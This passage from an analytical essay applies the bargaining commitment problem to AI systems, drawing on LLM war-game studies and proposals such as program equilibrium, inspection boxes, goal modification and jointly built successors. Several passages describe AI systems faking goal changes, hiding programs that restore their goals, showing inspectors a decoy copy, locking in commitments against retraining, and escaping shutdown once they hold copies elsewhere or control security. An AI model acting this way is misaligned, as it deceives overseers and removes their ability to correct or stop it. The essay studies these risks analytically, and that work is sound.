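They are much weaker evidence that the models would discover the incentive for themselves. The prompts assigned the roles of rising challenger and declining hegemon, and the hegemon's prompt included a warning that weakness would speed up its decline. One Claude player also justified acting at once on the grounds that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". In the rules Payne describes, fighting reduces both sides' forces, but the rising power does not grow stronger with time, so a declining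 player that waited would not have faced the power shift its prompt described.

The games also lack the bargaining range that makes war a puzzle. Victory depends on territory, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Fighting weakens both armies but does not reduce the territory at stake, so in the bargaining model the fraction destroyed and the strike threshold would both be zero. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds alarming. But a concession did not save anything the two sides could share, so it is hard to tell whether the models would also refuse a deal that made both better off.

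*Age of LLM* (2026) has a similar problem, even though its players can make binding agreements. In this one-on-one war game, models accepted only 1 of 14 peace proposals and 3 of 46 ceasefires. Peace gives each side 1 point and victory gives the winner 3. If the loser gets nothing, a model should refuse peace whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above one in three, so two evenly matched players should both refuse. War would then give the two sides 3 points in total and peace only 2, whereas Fearon assumes that war leaves them with less in total than peace.

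The wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour even when the decision stays the same. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) ran 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland between the United States and Denmark. Language that emphasised coercion increased escalation in all eight models tested, though by different amounts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

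It is hard to predict from a simulation what a model would do with real power. It might treat the simulation as fiction and choose dramatic actions that suit the story, in which case it could be more cautious in practice. Or it might refuse an openly described attack but carry out the same attack if its instructions made the decision look routine. Chupilkin warns that the explanations models write are produced under an experiment's instructions and cannot be read as direct evidence of a stable state of mind. Payne found that GPT-5.2 often recognised that restraint was making it lose and still chose restraint.

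No published experiment appears to have had language models bargain while power shifts between them. Chupilkin mentions shifting power as a possible topic for later experiments. Quek's game with students would be a good starting point, because its rules make the power shift real and leave something to gain from peace. An experimenter could describe the payoffs only in points, without calling either player a rising or declining power, and add the unreliable warnings suggested earlier for human players.

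Models may have learned in training the standard result that a large power shift leads to war, so the experiment should include versions where the shift is too small to justify fighting and versions with enforceable agreements. A model that responded to the incentives would stop attacking in these versions, while one repeating a familiar story about decline might still attack.

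## Whether AI systems can bind their future selves to a bargain

In the base example, war today gives the declining actor 0.56 of each pie and the rising actor 0.24, so both prefer any lasting split that gives the rising actor between 0.24 and 0.44. But the declining actor won't believe the rising actor's promise to accept 0.40, because the rising actor could get 0.48 by fighting after the power shift. It would believe the promise if the rising actor would lose more than 0.08 of a pie in every later period by breaking it, or couldn't break it. States have few ways to arrange either, but AI systems may have more because they are programs that others can copy, read and alter.

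### Why rationality is not enough

In online debates about AI, some people claim that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. They argue that fighting wastes resources and that well-informed agents should agree on who would win. Such agents could divide everything according to the expected result of a war, or simulate the war and promise to accept the outcome.

Fearon's commitment problem is the obvious objection to replacing war with a simulation, because a simulation gives neither side a reason to keep the resulting agreement. In the base example, the rising actor would win a simulated war today 30 percent of the time, so the two sides could agree to give it 30 percent of each pie. Both prefer this to a real war. But after the power shift, the rising actor would win 60 percent of simulations and would gain by demanding a new one.

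Defenders of the claim answer that a sufficiently rational agent could bind itself in advance. That makes the claim true by definition. It leaves open whether real AI systems will be able to bind themselves, because an agent can reason perfectly and still have no way to do so.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives some reasons to think that advanced AI systems will be better than states at binding their future selves to a bargain. The rising side could commit not to grow stronger, or to compensate its rival for the rival's loss of bargaining power. AI systems might make such commitments believable by letting others inspect copies of them, or by building a new system whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

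### Programs that read each other

The simplest model of inspection is program equilibrium, which the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Suppose two AI systems each choose once whether to attack or hold back. A system gets 4 if it attacks while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both attack, and 1 if only it holds back. Each system does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, so both attack and get 2.

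Now suppose that each system submits a program to choose for it, and that each program can read the other's code before choosing. Both systems submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Both programs hold back, and each system gets 3. A system that submitted anything else would be attacked and get at most 2, so neither has a reason to change.

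This arrangement fails if the two programs differ by even a single character. Caspar Oesterheld's more robust version holds back with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulated program holds back unconditionally, which leads each earlier program in the chain to hold back too. If that probability is 5 percent, this takes 20 steps on average. A rival that always attacks would catch the program holding back 5 percent of the time and would average 2.1, still less than 3.

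Programs like these could enforce a treaty in the base example. The declining actor's program would attack today unless the rising actor's program was written to take no more than 0.40 of each later pie. But players in a program game cannot replace their code once they submit it, whereas a rising AI system could submit the treaty program today and run a different one after the power shift. Program equilibrium shows what two systems could achieve if their code bound them, but not how to make it bind them for long enough.

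### Opening the code without exposing a weakness

Inspection can also endanger the system that allows it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. One has an army that may be weak or strong, and a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover the vulnerable point, which the other country could then attack. A country with a strong army may therefore refuse inspection, and if its rival thinks the army is probably weak, they go to war.

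The strong country can solve this by opening itself to inspection only if its rival has already committed to a settlement and to not exploiting the weak point. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that players who can make such conditional commitments can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others tried to punish it, including those that waste nothing. A player that breaks the agreement learns no secrets and is punished.

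They also suggest how AI systems might do this in practice. Each system places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the systems have agreed to reveal, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. Both sides have to trust the box, but they don't need a mediator to judge the case.

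A slow-growing system could use this method to prove its growth rate without revealing flaws in its software. That would prevent mistaken strikes against slow-growing systems, but a fast-growing one would still need some way to bind itself to a bargain.

Openness can also leave a system worse off than secrecy. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI system defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that can't tell which will raid only the surrounding fields. A system that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong when it is, so silence reveals a weak castle, which the attacker destroys. The system is better off being able to lie if a raid does it less than half as much harm as losing the castle. A declining AI system with poor defences might refuse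 full transparency for this reason, even if transparency would help it negotiate.

### Changing what the rising system wants

Miller and colleagues focus on a more drastic way to make promises believable, in which an AI system changes its own goals. If it visibly came to dislike breaking its word, it would keep a promise even when it had nothing left to fear. The change can be worthwhile by the system's original goals. In the base example, the rising actor expects a payoff of 0.24 if the declining actor attacks and 0.40 if an aversion to breaking treaties makes the deal credible.

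The rising actor could also adopt some of its rival's goals. Suppose it gives a weight of *w* to the declining actor's share and 1 − *w* to its own. After the power shift, breaking the treaty by war would increase its own share from 0.40 to 0.48 and reduce its rival's from 0.60 to 0.32. It therefore keeps the treaty if

0.28*w* > 0.08(1 − *w*),

which means *w* must be above about 0.22. The rising actor would not have to care about its rival as much as it cares about itself.

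According to Miller and colleagues, an AI system will usually change its goals only if it cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe the change. A system that quickly became the most powerful agent in its environment would probably not change its goals. A rising actor therefore has a motive to do so only while it still fears an attack.

An AI system that agrees to change its goals also has an incentive to cheat. It would do even better by its original goals if it only appeared to change them, or if it hid a program that would later restore them. The changed system would have reason to prevent this and would search itself for such a program, but the search uses resources and may fail. Its rival also has to consider that such a program may exist.

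Even a sincere change of goals might not last. Miller and colleagues describe a system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To form an alliance, both change their goals to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a third system, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their current goals the extra thumbtacks make up for having no paperclips. The first system now opposes what it originally wanted, after two changes that each seemed worthwhile at the time.

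An AI system could protect itself by refusing any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. That would protect its past self's interests, but not necessarily an ally's. In the base example, the declining actor would need the rising actor to keep the treaty even when a third system offered a better deal for breaking it.

### Building a successor together

The two systems could instead build a new system together, give it the goal of carrying out the treaty, and transfer their resources to it. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". In the base example, the new system would give 0.60 of each pie to the declining actor and 0.40 to the rising actor. Once the new system controlled enough resources, neither actor could overturn the division, so it would no longer matter which had been rising.

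But the transfer itself could provoke a war. The declining actor has a 70 percent chance of winning today. If the rising actor gives up its resources first and this chance rises above 75 percent, the declining actor prefers war to the 0.60 it would get from the treaty. If the declining actor goes first and the rising actor's chance of winning exceeds 50 percent, the rising actor prefers war to its treaty payoff of 0.40. The rising actor's chance of winning therefore has to stay between 25 and 50 percent during the transfer. The two sides could manage this by handing over their resources in small matching steps.

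The power shift also sets a deadline for the transfer. If the rising actor's chance of winning grows steadily from 0.3 to 0.6, it passes 0.5 when two thirds of the shift is complete. If the successor doesn't control enough by then to prevent an attack, the rising actor does better to break off the transfer. The declining actor would also need to know that its rival had not corrupted the successor's training or kept some of its computers out of the deal.

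### Whether the inspected system is the real one

All of these methods depend on checking a system that may be trying to deceive its inspector. A rising AI system could show its rival a copy that keeps treaties and run a different version itself. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a system must show that the code it shared actually governs its behaviour. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that their framework requires. A neural network's commitments may also be spread across its parameters in a form other systems cannot read, unless the developers coordinated in advance.

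The checks do not have to be perfect, though. Suppose both sides are very patient and the treaty will hold with probability *h*. The declining actor prefers the treaty to war today if

*h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*)*b* > 0.56,

where *s* is the rising actor's agreed share and *b* is what the declining actor gets if the treaty fails. In the base model, *b* is 0.52, because the rising actor takes only the 0.48 it could win in a war. If the rising actor fights, or demands as much as its rival will concede, *b* is 0.32. If it can seize everything without resistance, *b* is zero.

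| Rising actor's agreed share | Reliability needed if failure leaves its rival 0.52 | If failure leaves its rival 0.32 | If failure leaves its rival nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 17% | 55% | 74% |
| 0.34 | 29% | 71% | 85% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 86% | 93% |

A less reliable promise can still prevent war if the rising actor accepts a smaller share. If its share is 0.44, the top of the bargaining range, even a small doubt about its promise would provoke an attack.

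Inspection can provide some of this reliability. Suppose that 30 percent of rising systems that offer a treaty share are faking their commitment, and that inspection never rejects a genuine one. For an agreed share of 0.40, inspection needs to catch about 61 percent of fakes if failure would leave the declining actor 0.32, and about 83 percent if failure would leave it nothing. Weak inspection would also attract more fakes, so the required detection rates are probably higher.

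Checking one copy is not enough if others exist, because a rising AI system could bind the version its rival knows about and keep a stronger one offline. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the same difficulty for a state that wants to reassure its rivals about its AI. The state would have to prove that its known AI systems will not help it attack and that it has no secret systems that would. Proving the second claim might require tracking large amounts of compute across the country. *Demonstrating Restraint* also notes that anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. Inspectors would therefore have to establish that nobody had altered the model since that training.

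### Binding later versions

The commitment also has to survive improvements to the system. One approach is for each version to help build the next only if the next will keep the same commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses such a chain for AI systems that respect other countries' sovereignty, and predicts that it would be extremely difficult to achieve. Developers can't yet reliably control how a single model behaves, and an error in any version could pass to all the later ones.

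Even unlikely errors would add up over many replacements. If a commitment had a 95 percent chance of surviving each replacement, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten. A declining system that feared losing everything would accept an agreed share of 0.40 only if the commitment had at least a 93 percent chance of surviving. The chance would fall below that threshold after the second replacement.

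Developers might also object to making an AI system's commitments permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that many researchers consider the ability to change a system's goals a prerequisite for reducing accidents, and that a chain of fixed commitments would deliberately suppress this ability. The same technology could make bad goals permanent. But a developer that kept the ability to retrain its system for safety could also remove the system's treaty commitments, so the rising system might sincerely promise restraint and still be unable to guarantee it.

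### Getting the devices ready in time

Clifton warns that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or examine each other's inner workings. If so, early systems might be little better than humans at making commitments. They might also fall behind rivals if they spent time and resources on becoming more transparent.

This pressure could make a power shift more dangerous. Suppose the shift will be 0.22, just below the strike threshold of 0.25. If the declining system's work on transparency slows its own growth and adds 0.05, the shift rises to 0.27 and the declining system has a reason to attack. If the rising system does the work instead, its own growth slows and the shift becomes smaller. The rising system has a reason to accept slower growth to avoid war, but only while it is still weak enough to fear one.

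Better technology may not solve every problem. Clifton suggests that very complex AI civilisations might need resource-intensive simulations to predict each other's willingness to fight, and might be unable to verify what the other side discloses.

### Commitments that clash

Even perfect commitment devices can lead to war if two systems use them to make incompatible demands. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has made itself unwilling to accept less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but if both agents have done this, they can't agree and both get nothing.

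Something similar could happen in the base example. Suppose each side can make a tough or a moderate commitment without seeing the other's choice. The rising actor gets 0.34, the middle of the bargaining range, if both are moderate, 0.42 if only it is tough, and 0.26 if only the declining actor is tough. If both are tough, they fight.

There are peaceful equilibria in which one side is tough and the other gives way, but they may disagree about which should give way. In another equilibrium, each side is tough 80 percent of the time, and they fight 64 percent of the time. A perfect forecast of the power shift would not help them choose between these outcomes.

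Clifton proposes a series of fallback commitments. If two systems' first commitments clash, they move to a second bargaining process, and then to a third if necessary. In the example, both could agree in advance to use 0.34 whenever their demands were incompatible. This would remove the risk of war, but they would still have to agree on the fallback.

He also cautions that a small improvement in the ability to make commitments could increase losses from conflict. An actor whose threats have become more credible may make more of them, and it then has to carry out the ones that fail. He says some game-theoretic modelling at his organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supports this. A rising AI system might become able to make binding threats before its rivals can verify its binding promises.

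### How a powerful state might reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* also compares ways for the United States to make a promise of restraint believable if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. The paper is about states, but a rising AI system would face a similar problem. Measures that would be burdensome today may be trivial for a much stronger country, and leaders who sincerely intend restraint may change their minds or lose office.

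The analysis compares several kinds of costly signal. Spending money just to show good intentions does not work in its model, because a state that plans to exploit its advantage gains even more from avoiding a preventive attack than a well-intentioned state does, and would be willing to pay as well. Public promises work only if breaking them would harm the state more than exploitation would benefit it. Losing its reputation is unlikely to do that much harm on its own, since an overwhelmingly powerful state would depend less on others' opinion.

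A more promising option is a deposit that the state would lose by breaking its promise. In the base example, the rising actor could gain 0.08 of a pie in every period by breaking a treaty that gave it 0.40. With a discount factor of 0.95, this gain is worth 1.6 pies. A one-time deposit would be too small, because only one pie is available before the shift. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests placing large numbers of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control and using them remotely. The host could destroy them after a violation. This deposit would keep its value while the owner needed the chips, but a fast-growing owner might soon be able to replace them.

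Other proposals would make the attack itself difficult. Weapons could be built to fire only in response to aggression, or a first strike could automatically shut down the attacker's own data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to continue lifting them. But automatic systems would need reliable ways to recognise an attack. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, or a rival might fake an attack by the owner to shut down the owner's data centres.

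In the model, a declining actor holds back from war only if the probability that a restrained state later becomes aggressive is no greater than the loss from war now divided by the loss from exploitation. If a treaty gives the declining actor 0.60 and war gives it 0.56, the loss from war is 0.04. If exploitation would leave it with nothing, the loss from exploitation is 0.60, so it can tolerate a probability of at most about 7 percent.

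*Demonstrating Restraint* is more optimistic when rivals are unsure whether an overwhelming advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it. This optimism depends partly on poor forecasting, because a rival that could accurately predict the advantage would require a much stronger guarantee. But if the forecast also showed that the advantage would be temporary, the guarantee would only have to last until the rival caught up.

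### Enforcement by a third party

Two AI systems may not have to bind themselves if someone else can punish whichever one breaks a deal. The obvious candidates are the people who run data centres, the companies that own the systems, and courts or governments with authority over both. Di Giovanni and Clifton see their devices as most useful where central institutions have failed or don't exist.

Uncertain enforcement could be enough to make a rising system keep a treaty. Suppose that if the system breaks the treaty, a third party shuts it down with probability *e*, leaving it with nothing. If the treaty gives the system 0.40 and breaking it would yield 0.48 without a shutdown, the system keeps the treaty as long as *e* is above about 17 percent. If it could demand 0.68, the most its rival would concede after the shift, *e* must be above 41 percent. If it could take everything without a damaging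 fight, *e* must be above 60 percent.

A long-term promise between AI systems has to be enforceable after the power shift. A company that can easily shut down its AI system today may be unable to do so once the system has copies elsewhere or controls the company's security. A third party can't enforce such a promise if the rising actor will soon become more powerful than it, and the declining actor may foresee this. An enforcer is more useful if it gains power along with the systems or controls something they will still need, such as electricity.

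The third party must also be willing to act. Human operators might refuse to enforce a bargain that two AI systems made without them, especially if it divided resources that belonged to people. They would have more reason to enforce a simpler rule against attacks, because they would suffer much of the damage. In the base example, enforcing this rule would remove the declining actor's option to strike now and the rising actor's option to fight later. The two systems would then keep whatever division their operators or courts upheld, and neither would have a reason to start a war because its chances of winning had changed.

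### What a good forecast adds

If the two sides have a working commitment device, a forecast helps them set the terms. In the base example, a shift of 0.2 would not provoke war, so the rising actor could expect 0.40 without a treaty and would have no reason to sign one for less. If the shift will be 0.3, it faces an attack and would benefit from any enforceable share above 0.24. The declining actor also needs the forecast to decide how large a penalty to require for breaking the treaty. To enforce a share of 0.40, the penalty must be above 0.08 of a pie per period if the shift is 0.3, but above 0.24 if the shift is 0.5. If the treaty is based on too low a forecast, the penalty will be too small to stop the rising actor from breaking it after the larger shift.

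Without a commitment device, the declining actor learns from the same forecast only that it will get 0.52 from peace and 0.56 from war. The rising actor has nothing useful to offer, even if it agrees with every number.

If a commitment device is possible but not yet ready, an accurate forecast of when power will shift could give the two sides time to build and test it. A declining actor that knows the date can safely wait until just before the shift, as in Krainin's delayed wars. If it knows only that the shift is likely to come soon, it risks losing the chance to attack in each period it waits. However, an actor that knows the date also knows exactly when to attack if the two sides fail to make a binding agreement.
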